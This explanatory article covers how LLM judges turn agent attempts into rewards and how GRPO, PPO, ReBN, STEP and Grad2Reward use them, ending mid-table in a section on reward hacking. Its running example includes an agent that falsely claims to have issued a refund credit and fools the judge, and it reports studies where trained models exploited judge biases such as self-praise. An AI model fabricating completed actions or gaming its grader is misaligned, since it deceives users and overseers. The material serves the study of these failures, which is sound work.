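1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task. OpenPipe recommends four to eight, since a very large group can confuse the judge.
2. Code puts all the attempts into one prompt and includes the parts they share, such as the shop's rules, only once.
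3. An LLM judge writes a short explanation and a score from 0 to 1 for each attempt.
4. The scores become the rewards.

Seeing the runs side by side may help the judge notice, for example, that Run A's record contains a call that issues the credit and Run D's does not. OpenPipe argues that language models find it easier to rank several solutions than to score one in isolation, and that GRPO, a training algorithm that compares attempts at the same task, needs only relative scores. kcorbitt, an OpenPipe co-founder, adds in the announcement *Show HN* that ranking avoids having to calibrate the judge, which means making its scores comparable from one call to the next.

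RULER passes on the scores themselves, so their spacing affects the update as well as their ranking. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 reinforce the middle attempt, but lowering its score to 0.2 discourages it, though the ranking stays the same. OpenPipe's claim that only the ranking matters is therefore slightly too strong.

OpenPipe reports that models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. This evidence is limited because OpenPipe developed RULER and tested only four tasks. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) provides separate evidence that ranking responses is more repeatable than scoring them one by one, though a repeatable ranking can still be wrong. It took 500 prompts with eight responses each and assigned the rewards four times. The average variance of a response's reward was 0.026 when the judge scored responses one by one and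 0.016 when it ranked the group.

Unlike scoring against a fixed standard, ranking can also force the judge to invent differences between attempts. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a training library with a mode in which the judge must put all attempts in strict order, even if two are equally good. Training then acts on the invented difference. If all four refund attempts announce a credit that doesn't exist, the judge still has to rank one of them first, perhaps for its polite wording.

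OpenPipe lets developers add an independent reward, such as the result of a database check, to RULER's scores. This helps when at least one attempt passes the check. If all the attempts fail, the check adds the same amount to each score, so their ranking doesn't change.

### From the judge's text to the reward

The details of how code turns an LLM judge's text into a number can affect training as much as the choice of format.

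*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) documents each step from the judge's prompt to the final score for a model that answers scientific questions. The prompt tells the judge to be a strict evaluator and contains the question, the response, a source passage that the policy never sees, and a numbered list of criteria with their weights and required elements. The judge must reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a score for each criterion, a total and a brief justification. It may award part of a criterion's weight. Code then divides the points awarded by the total weight.

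The prompt needs careful wording when a criterion describes a fault. In Run A, the correct answer to "pays cash" is false, even though the attempt is good. Zhang and colleagues therefore tell their judge to report whether the described behaviour is present, not whether the response is good, and include worked examples. If the judge answered true for Run A, the reward would fall from 1.0 to 0.6.

#### When the judge's reply cannot be read

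When the judge's reply is malformed or the request fails, Bhattarai and colleagues give the attempt a reward of 0, while NVIDIA's example from the first section gives 0.5. A newer NVIDIA wrapper function records 0 when the judge call fails, but sets the attempt aside so that the failure doesn't crash the scoring. OpenPipe's recommended setting drops the whole group. AgentTune raises an error if a reward function fails completely because, as Lyngkhoi and colleagues write, "training against a dead signal is worse than a crash".

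The differences matter because training compares attempts. If the judge's reply about Run A is unreadable and the run gets a reward of 0, the best of the four refund attempts is scored as the worst, and training discourages it. If such failures are random, they only add noise. But if they happen more often on long or unusual attempts, the policy learns to avoid such attempts. Dropping the attempt avoids the false penalty, but the attempt then contributes nothing to training.

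Bhattarai and colleagues observed that zero rewards became less common during training. The model may have been giving fewer bad answers, but its answers may also have become easier for the judge to process.

#### Limits on the score

Many systems also clip the score to a permitted range. Bhattarai and colleagues clip rewards to between 0 and 1 in case the judge awards more points than the rubric allows. This is harmless with their rubrics, which have no negative weights. With Zhang and colleagues' formula, the same clipping would raise Run C's score from −0.17 to 0, so paying cash would score no worse than doing nothing.

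Clamping can also enforce a rule. AgentTune can cap the judge's score at 0.2 when an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved, on the assumption that the agent made the answer up. An agent could get around this by copying a few words from the documents. A similar cap for the refund task would be harder to get around if it applied whenever the agent announces a credit but the tool log contains none.

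#### Random and systematic errors

An LLM judge, like the policy, can respond differently to the same input. Developers reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. Bhattarai and colleagues set it to 0.1, and NVIDIA's example sets it to 0.

Another option is to judge more than once. According to *ML Infrastructure*, a blog post on the NeMo Gym library, one of the library's judges checks whether two answers are equivalent, then checks again with the answers swapped. It can return 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0.5 presumably covers cases where the two checks disagree.

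A rubric has a similar averaging effect. Suppose that each criterion's verdict has a random error with variance $\tau^2$ and that the errors are independent. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the reward is then

$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_k w_k^2}{\left(\sum_k |w_k|\right)^2}$$

For the refund weights, the fraction is 30/100, so the reward has 30% of the variance of a single verdict. Four equal weights would reduce this to 25%. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the verdicts doesn't help with systematic errors.

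The method improved the model on a measure that doesn't depend on the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main, a multiple-choice science test, after training. Its average reward on held-out questions with rubrics rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but those scores came from the same judge used in training. Both results come from a single training run.

### Agreement with humans and usefulness for training

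Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or of a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues did both. They first compared each member of a panel of three frontier models with human graders and found F1 scores between 79.4% and 81.3%, about as close as human graders come to one another. They then compared cheaper judges with the panel's majority vote. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. This difference mattered a great deal when they trained policies with the two judges, but overall agreement can also be a misleading measure of a judge's value for training.

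In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 and compared the scores with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get bad ones, so a judge that recognises this will agree with the reference fairly well even if it can't tell which response to a given prompt is best. Training that compares attempts at the same task depends on the judge being able to tell which attempt is better.

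Part of the problem was that GPT-5's scores often tied. It used only about 20 different values and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time. When Landesberg used the scores to pick the best of four responses, he got 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

Landesberg also tested pairwise judging on 7,000 pairs. Having GPT-5 choose between two responses, instead of scoring each separately, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. The absolute figures are somewhat too high because 500 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, but both methods were tested on the same pairs. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many responses that it had scored equally. Landesberg studied the selection of finished responses, so it is uncertain how much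 pairwise judging would improve training.

A judge can also agree poorly with a reference and still be useful. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with their panel on only 61.9% of medical verdicts, mostly because it passed too many criteria, while GPT-OSS-20B agreed on 90.4%. Zhang and colleagues used judges from the same two model families to guide a search, in which a policy writes several possible continuations of an answer and the judge selects which to keep. A stronger model then graded the finished answers, and it rated those chosen with the Qwen judge higher than those chosen with the GPT-OSS judge in all 12 comparisons.

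The two studies used different prompts and possibly different releases of the Qwen model. In the search, the judge gave an overall score from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict on each criterion. The two studies' results may also be compatible, because a judge that is too generous to every answer often disagrees with the reference but may still rank the answers correctly.

### Which protocols trained better policies

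Zhang and colleagues then tested directly whether better judging leads to better policies. They varied how the judge worked, trained a policy with each version and compared the results. The policies answered medical and scientific questions in text, without tools, so the findings may not carry over fully to agents.

They used two measures of how well a judge separates the responses in a group. The *tie rate* is the share of pairs in a group with identical rewards, averaged over groups. For a group with $m$ responses and rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_m$, the share is

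$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \mathbb{I}\left[r_a = r_b\right]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two rewards are equal and 0 if not. The *uniformity rate* is the share of groups in which all responses receive the same reward, so that training learns nothing from them. In Zhang and colleagues' example, six responses earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The six equal rewards make 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 53.6%, but the group isn't uniform. For the refund runs, the pass-or-fail score ties A with B and C with D, which is two pairs out of six. The rubric produces no ties.

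The policies were two Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The training judge was either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. Each policy trained on about 17,000 medical or 16,000 scientific questions, with eight responses per question, and GPT-OSS-120B graded it on two tests in the same field. In the default protocol, the judge graded one criterion per call, writing a critique before answering true or false.

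| Change to the protocol | Tests on which it gave the best policy | Effect on ties |
|---|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 10 of 16 | Fewer in all 8 settings |
| The verdict first and the critique after it | 12 of 16, among three options | No consistent effect |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | More in 7 of 8 settings |

Ratings helped mainly with the more capable judge, where they won seven of eight comparisons. Yet with that judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better judgments don't always produce better policies, and suggest that finer scores help because they leave fewer ties. The evidence is suggestive but weak. Ratings won 10 of 16 comparisons overall, and a fair coin would do at least that well about 23% of the time. Many of the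 differences were also within the variation between repeated runs. The accuracy figures are hard to compare too, since a rating gets partial credit for being close.

The order of verdict and critique had a clearer effect. The judge could write the critique first, which was the default, write the verdict first, or give a verdict with no critique. With the small judge, putting the verdict before the critique gave a better policy than the default on all eight tests. On one science test, the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose from 0.302 to 0.346. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes a faulty critique and then follows it, which could explain why the common practice of having a language model reason before it answers did worse here.

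This result also suggests that ties don't explain everything. When the small judge gave the verdict first, it produced more ties in all four settings but still trained better policies. Breaking ties helps only if the distinctions are right, since even a judge that returned random numbers would produce almost no ties.

Putting all criteria into one call saves money, but it made the small judge less accurate. The judge approved more criteria, especially those at the beginning and middle of the list. In one science setting, the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The resulting policy's scores fell surprisingly little, from 0.516 to 0.494 on one test and from 0.558 to 0.547 on the other. GPT-OSS-20B handled the full list much better.

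Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and the same kind of model as its judge. Ratings did better on three of the four tests. Giving the verdict first also beat the default on three, but on the fourth, a medical test, the verdict-first policy scored 0.498 and the default policy 0.533, a larger difference than any of the verdict-first gains. Judging all criteria together did better on two tests and worse on two.

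## How that number changes the policy

### The policy gradient

To raise the average reward $J(\theta)$, the training algorithm needs the *gradient* of $J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. It can't find this direction by tracing the reward back through the shop, because nobody can differentiate a database query. The policy gradient gets around this by using only the policy's own probabilities:

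$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x) \right]$$

Here $p_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability that trajectory $\tau$ occurs on task $x$. The formula holds because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Since the right-hand side is an average over attempts, the algorithm can estimate it by letting the agent make some. In practice, it replaces the reward with the *advantage* $A$, which measures how much better an attempt scored than some baseline. For $N$ attempts, the estimate is

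$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

For each action in each attempt, the algorithm computes the change to the weights that would make that action more likely in that situation. It multiplies each change by the attempt's advantage and adds up the results. A positive advantage pushes the action's log-probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and doubling the advantage doubles the push. Because the probabilities of all possible next actions sum to one, making one action more likely makes others less likely.

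*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training LLM judges, points out that the formula assumes the reward doesn't depend on the weights being trained. A reward from a database query or a frozen judge meets this condition. If the policy's current weights also do the judging, the exact gradient has a second term for how the weights affect the score.

### Text that the policy did not write

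The log-probability of a trajectory splits into two sums:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \log P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The first sum covers the agent's actions, and the second covers the environment's responses, such as tool results. The second sum doesn't contain $\theta$, so its gradient is zero and it drops out of the update.

Software has to exclude text the agent didn't write, such as an order record, because the model can compute a probability for that text just as it can for its own. If the algorithm treated the record in Run A as the agent's writing, the run's positive advantage would train the policy to produce order records, and the policy might learn to invent a purchase date instead of looking one up. LEGO-RL therefore trains only on the policy's own tokens.

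### GRPO's group average

The four refund runs scored 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 under the rubric. If the algorithm used these rewards directly, it would try to make all four runs more likely, including the one that paid cash. Good runs would eventually become the most likely because higher rewards produce larger updates, but the gradient estimate would be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards reduces the noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, because the updates from a constant reward cancel out on average.

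Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the average score of several attempts at the same task as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \delta}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. For the refund runs, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.255. If the judge accepts the false claim in Run D and scores the run 1.0, the mean rises to 0.775 and the standard deviation to 0.286.

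| Run | Correct score | Advantage | Score if Run D fools the judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, does everything right | 1.0 | 1.18 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| B, never checks the date | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| C, pays cash | 0.3 | −1.57 | 0.3 | −1.66 |
| D, claims a credit it never issued | 0.7 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.79 |

When the judge accepts the false claim, training reinforces it exactly as strongly as the honest success. The error also affects runs that the judge scored correctly. Run A loses a third of its advantage, and Run B loses most of its advantage.

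Even with correct scores, training on this group does not discourage Run D, because its score equals the average. If the agent had repeated Run A instead of paying cash, Run D's advantage would have been −1.35, and Run B's would have fallen from 0.39 to −0.58. The same behaviour with the same score can therefore be reinforced in one group and discouraged in another.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If eight attempts all fail and the judge passes one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The division also magnifies trivial differences. Scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 give the last attempt an advantage of about 1.73, which is more than Run A gets even though Run A has a much clearer lead.

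#### When all the scores are the same

In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores, because every advantage is zero. This is true whether the attempts were all perfect, all failures, or all false claims that the judge accepted. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves the more general rule that adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

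They also prove a narrower result about a judge that always gives the same score. In their system, a planner writes out its reasoning and a second, frozen model uses that reasoning to produce an answer. Half of the planner's reward comes from a check of the answer. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by its *uplift*, the amount by which it raises the second model's success rate. If the quality score is always $c$, the expected reward is

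$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,q_0$$

where $q$ is the success rate with the reasoning and $q_0$ the rate without it. Within a group, $c$ and $q_0$ are the same for every attempt, so only $q$ affects the ranking. The planner can still learn from the check of the answer, but the judge adds nothing to the ranking.

This nearly happened in practice. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to act as the judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. With this judge, the trained planner's system averaged 51.5% on four coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3% when the answer check was the only reward. A reward model trained to tell sound reasoning from subtly flawed reasoning on the same problem brought the average to 54.9%.

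Groups in which every attempt gets the same score also waste computation. With pass-or-fail scoring and eight attempts per group, this happens in about 66% of groups when the agent's success rate on a task is 5% or 95%. At a success rate of 50%, it happens in fewer than 1%, so the agent learns the most from tasks of medium difficulty.

### PPO's learned baseline

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model to provide the baseline. This *critic* predicts the remaining reward from the history so far. In the simplest version, a step's advantage is the resulting change in the prediction plus any reward received at that step.

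Suppose a critic predicts 0.70 at the start of Run C, 0.75 after the lookup, and 0.30 after the cash payment. The lookup then has an advantage of 0.05, and the payment has an advantage of −0.45. GRPO would give an advantage of −1.57 to both actions and to the accurate explanation that followed.

PPO can therefore locate a mistake within an attempt, but only if the critic's predictions are good. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) compared several algorithms on eight tasks in *GEM*, a library of training environments. PPO did best on Sudoku, a long task in their setup, which they attribute to a well-trained critic. It did poorly on Minesweeper, which they cite as evidence that accurate critics are hard to train.

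GRPO needs no critic, but its comparison works only for runs that start from the same point. After the first action, the four refund runs are in different situations, so their average reward is a poor guide to how well any one of them is going. Computing a separate group average for each step would require several new attempts from every intermediate state, which would soon become unmanageable.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

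The estimated gradient is reliable only near the policy that produced the attempts. Yet algorithms often make several updates from one batch, and some attempts may come from a slightly older copy of the policy. PPO and GRPO therefore clip the update. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, a paper on giving separate rewards to single tokens, use the standard form. For each token, the algorithm maximizes

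$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token that had a probability of 30%. If its advantage is positive, the push stops once the probability reaches 36%. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 24%. The minimum in the formula ensures that clipping never blocks a correction. If other changes have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 20%, the algorithm can still raise it.

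Clipping limits the change from one batch, but the next batch starts from the new policy, so many small changes can add up. Many developers therefore also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$J(\theta) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)}\right]$$

The expression after $\beta$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's behaviour differs from that of the starting model, written as "ref". The penalty helps preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, such as writing fluent English.

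However, the penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. For a plain reward without group normalisation, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each attempt's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and correct scores, the probability of Run A relative to Run D rises about 20-fold. If Run D fools the judge, both runs get the same factor, so training doesn't make the honest success any more likely relative to the false claim. Developers may also set the penalty very low or leave it out. Chen and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.001 in their agent experiments, and the objective in *Grad2Reward* has no such term.

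### One score for every step

*Credit assignment* means working out which actions caused a result. GRPO with a single final score doesn't do this, because it gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. In Run B, training reinforces issuing a credit without checking the date. In Run C, it discourages the lookup as strongly as the cash payment.

Runs A, C and D all begin with the lookup, and their advantages of 1.18, −1.57 and 0 add up to −0.39. Run B, which skips the lookup, has an advantage of 0.39. Training on this group therefore makes the agent less likely to start with the lookup, even though the rubric rewards it and the judge made no mistakes. This happens because two of the three runs that began with the lookup went wrong later.

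Much of this noise cancels over many groups. If looking up the order leads to higher scores, attempts that include it will do better on average, and the policy gradient will make that step more likely. But averaging over more attempts doesn't correct for a harmful step that never lowers the score. If the judge checked only for the credit, training would reinforce Run B as strongly as Run A.

Longer attempts make the noise worse. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) cites a code-repair setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. One wrong tool call on the third turn can make such an attempt fail, and dozens of correct actions then share the penalty. Chen and colleagues manually compared 100 failed attempts at computer tasks with successful ones. They found that 78 of the failed attempts contained sequences of steps identical to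 those in a successful attempt, and they counted about 39% of the steps in failed attempts as valid.

#### What it would take to measure a step's contribution

The direct way to measure a step's effect is to return to that point and try a different action. For Run C, a developer could restore the shop's database to its state just before the cash payment, have the agent issue the credit instead, and let it finish. Running each version several times and comparing the average scores would show how much the payment lowered the score. Zhang proves that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate if both versions start from the same full state and continue under the same conditions. Feeding the earlier conversation back to the model isn't enough if the environment has changed since.

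Without such experiments, we may not even be able to tell from a log whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools based on something the log doesn't record, and always succeeds. The first tool might have worked every time and the second only when the agent chose it, or the other way round. The log would be the same in both cases.

### Ways to give steps their own credit

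#### Judging intermediate work

A judge can score each step instead of the whole attempt. In the refund task, it could score the lookup in Run C highly and the payment poorly. Zhang treats these scores as proxies for a step's real contribution unless someone has calibrated them against what happens when the agent continues from that step. A step can look sensible and still make no difference to the outcome. The survey doesn't rank step-level judges against other methods because the studies it covers differ too much to compare their results directly.

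Han and colleagues ran a related test, but they scored each piece of reasoning as a whole rather than step by step. When they added the trained model's quality score to the reward without measuring uplift, the coding average was 51.6%, slightly below the 52.3% from checking answers alone. Multiplying the same score by the uplift raised the average to 54.9%. In this experiment, then, judging the intermediate work helped only when combined with a measurement of what that work achieved. That measurement takes a lot of compute, because the second model has to attempt each problem several times with the reasoning and several times without it.

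#### Rewards at every turn

Some environments can give a reward as soon as the agent has earned it. The algorithm can then use the *return* of each action, which counts only the rewards from that point on:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and lower values reduce the weight of later rewards. Liu and colleagues subtract the average return of all actions in the batch from each action's return, then divide by the standard deviation. They call this Return Batch Normalization (ReBN).

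Suppose that the refund environment pays 0.2 for the lookup, 0.3 for the credit and 0.1 for the explanation, and deducts 0.4 for a cash payment. The four totals are then each 0.4 below the original scores, so GRPO's advantages stay the same. With $\gamma = 1$ and a batch that contains only the ten actions of Runs A to D, the two methods give these advantages:

| Action | GRPO | ReBN |
|---|---|---|
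| Run A, looks up the order | 1.18 | 1.73 |
| Run A, issues the credit | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| Run A, explains the rule | 1.18 | −0.28 |
| Run C, looks up the order | −1.57 | −1.08 |
| Run C, pays cash | −1.57 | −1.89 |
| Run C, explains the rule | −1.57 | −0.28 |

ReBN no longer penalizes the explanation in Run C for the payment that came before it. It still partly penalizes the lookup for that payment, because the lookup's return includes everything that happened afterwards. The explanations get small negative values because little reward is left to collect at the end of an attempt. These values cancel out over many batches but add noise to each one.

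In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GRPO did reasonably well on the three single-turn tasks but fell behind on Sudoku and a number-guessing game, where the environment gives rewards at every turn. ReBN matched or beat GRPO and PPO on all eight tasks, though Liu and colleagues developed ReBN and report these results mainly as learning curves. ReBN's benefit also depends on intermediate rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma$ is 1, every action in an attempt has the same return, so ReBN, like GRPO, can't separate good steps from bad ones.

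A lower $\gamma$ also rewards speed. In the guessing game, the agent must find a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. With lower values of $\gamma$, the agent took close to the number of turns needed when repeatedly halving the range, which is about 5.6. GRPO in its usual form doesn't reward speed, because it adds up the rewards without discounting them.

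#### STEP's weighting by success rate

STEP, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, discards failed attempts, so it never punishes the correct steps in them. Each action in a successful attempt gets the advantage

$$A = (1 - \hat{s})\, r$$

where $\hat{s}$ is a running estimate of how often the agent succeeds at the task. If two of the four refund runs pass, the actions in Runs A and B each get 0.5, and a success on a harder task would count for more. Run B's habit of skipping the lookup still gets reinforced, and the cash payment in Run C goes unpunished. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that successful attempts can contain poor actions and that failed ones may contain useful steps.

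STEP also changes which tasks the agent practises. When the agent already does a task well, STEP replaces most repetitions of it with tasks the agent sometimes fails. A repetition has about a 95% chance of being replaced if the task's success rate is 90%, and about a 5% chance if it is 30%. For tasks with a success rate of 20% or less, the policy proposes alternative actions at each step of a successful attempt, and training favours those that match the original action. This creates more training data without running the environment again, but it treats every action in a successful attempt as correct.

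| Training method | OSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| GRPO on whole attempts | 18.9% | 31.0% |
| GRPO on separate steps, with a shared advantage | 21.1% | 34.0% |
| STEP | 23.8% | 45.7% |

The weighting contributed little to these gains. Without the new choice of tasks or the extra actions, STEP reached 21.4% on OSWorld, compared with 21.1% for GRPO on separate steps. The choice of tasks mattered more, since removing it alone lowered the result from 23.8% to 21.7%. Part of the gap between the two GRPO versions may also come from their different turn limits on OSWorld, 30 for separate steps and 20 for whole attempts.

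The OSWorld results also include the 128 tasks used for training. Success on those rose from 41.4% to 62.5%, a gain of about 27 tasks. The gain on the full benchmark of 369 tasks was about 26, so there was no overall gain on the tasks outside the training set. AndroidWorld gives better evidence of general improvement, because the published figures imply that success on its 73 tasks outside the training set rose from about 30% to 45%.

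#### Grad2Reward's use of the judge's gradients

Grad2Reward looks inside the judge to find out which parts of an answer influenced its verdict. It works as follows.

1. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting policy, reads the question, the answer and one criterion from a rubric, and answers true or false.
2. For each token in the answer, the algorithm computes how a small change in the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, would change the log-probability of the verdict.
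3. It multiplies this gradient by the embedding to estimate how much the token contributed to the verdict.
4. It converts the estimates into positive shares that sum to one, and divides the reward for the criterion among the tokens in those proportions.
5. Each token's advantage depends on the rewards from that token to the end of the answer, compared with those at every position in every answer in the group.

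This requires one backward pass through the judge for each criterion an answer meets, but no step-level labels. The developer needs access to the judge's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on medical and scientific questions, with a stronger model grading the final answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the method scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, compared with 65.9 when trained using GRPO with a single score per answer. The strongest competing method, RuscaRL, which also uses one score per answer but guides the policy with the rubric, reached 67.0. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method beat RuscaRL by 3.8 points on the medical benchmark HealthBench and by 1.1 on ResearchQA. The policies answered in text and used no tools, so the results don't show how well the method would work on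 an agent's long record of actions.

The gradients also show only what influenced the judge's verdict, which may differ from what happened. If a judge that reads only the conversation passes Run D, the words that influenced it most are probably those announcing the credit. Grad2Reward would then give the largest share of the reward to that false claim.

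## When training exploits the judge's mistakes

A false claim that the judge accepts as true gets a high reward, whether training spreads that reward over the whole attempt or concentrates it on a few words. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward while defeating the purpose of the task. The policy can do this without understanding the judge, because each update reinforces whatever scored well.

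### Why training amplifies bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for a response $y$ to a task $x$ as

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the response and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The bias $B$ comes from the judge's systematic preferences, for instance for long answers or flattery. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while the average true quality stays level or falls.

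A judge's bias is harmful when it raises the score for something the policy can do more often, such as announcing a credit. Noise in the scores mostly cancels out over many attempts, and a bias that raises every score in a group equally has no effect in GRPO.

Suppose that in 98% of refund attempts the agent issues the credit but skips both the lookup and the explanation, which earns 0.7 under the rubric. In the other 2%, the agent makes Run D's false claim, and the judge accepts it and gives 1.0. Suppose also that the correct score for that 2% is 0.4, so the bias in their favour is 0.6.

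Under a KL penalty, the best policy weights each attempt's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share of false claims therefore becomes

$$\frac{0.02\, e^{1.0/0.1}}{0.02\, e^{1.0/0.1} + 0.98\, e^{0.7/0.1}} \approx 0.29$$

| | Before training | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false claims | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Average score from the judge | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
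| Average true quality | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The judge never changes in this example. A developer who tested it on the starting model would find that it misjudges about 2% of attempts, but it misjudges about 89% of attempts by the policy trained with the weaker penalty.

The outcome also depends on what else the starting model does. If another 2% of attempts had been complete and honest, like Run A, they would also have earned 1.0. With $\beta = 0.05$, honest successes and false claims would then each have made up about 47% of attempts after training. If instead only one attempt in 50,000 had made the false claim at the start, false claims would have reached only 0.8%. A judge can therefore have a serious bias that training never exploits.

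Wang and colleagues tested this by building judges with known biases. One LLM judge scored the response normally, and a second added 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They used each bias to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect the feature was too rare in the other two for the model to discover in the available time.

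Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin later when responses with the feature were worse than average early in training, because ordinary learning then discouraged the feature. Self-praise was the slowest to appear on both tasks but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, but training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered its score to 36.1. These findings come from only six runs.

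### Training score and reference score

Wang and colleagues could watch the bias grow because they had added it themselves. In ordinary training, a developer sees only the total score, not how much of it comes from the bias. Developers usually compare two scores instead: the *training score*, which training maximises, and a *reference score*, which a stronger judge gives the same outputs and training never uses.

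*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured these two scores for trained reward models. The reference score rises with the training score at first, then peaks and declines as optimization continues. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the reference score. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores is weak evidence of reward hacking, because Claude may be stricter. The fall in the reference score is better evidence, because constant strictness would lower the whole curve without making it turn downwards. However,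 the fall could also come from changes in the reference judge's errors as the policy changes.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used this comparison to test how much the training judge's quality matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and, separately, on scientific ones, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference score.

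GPT-4o-mini was the weaker judge, and it wrongly passed criteria more often than it wrongly failed them. On scientific answers from the untrained model, it wrongly passed 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passed 5.5% and wrongly failed 2.4%.

To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

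$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\, N\, U}{\sum w\, N}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all test questions. Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $U$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If new credits are worth 20 points in total and the panel unanimously rejects credits worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
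|---|---|---|
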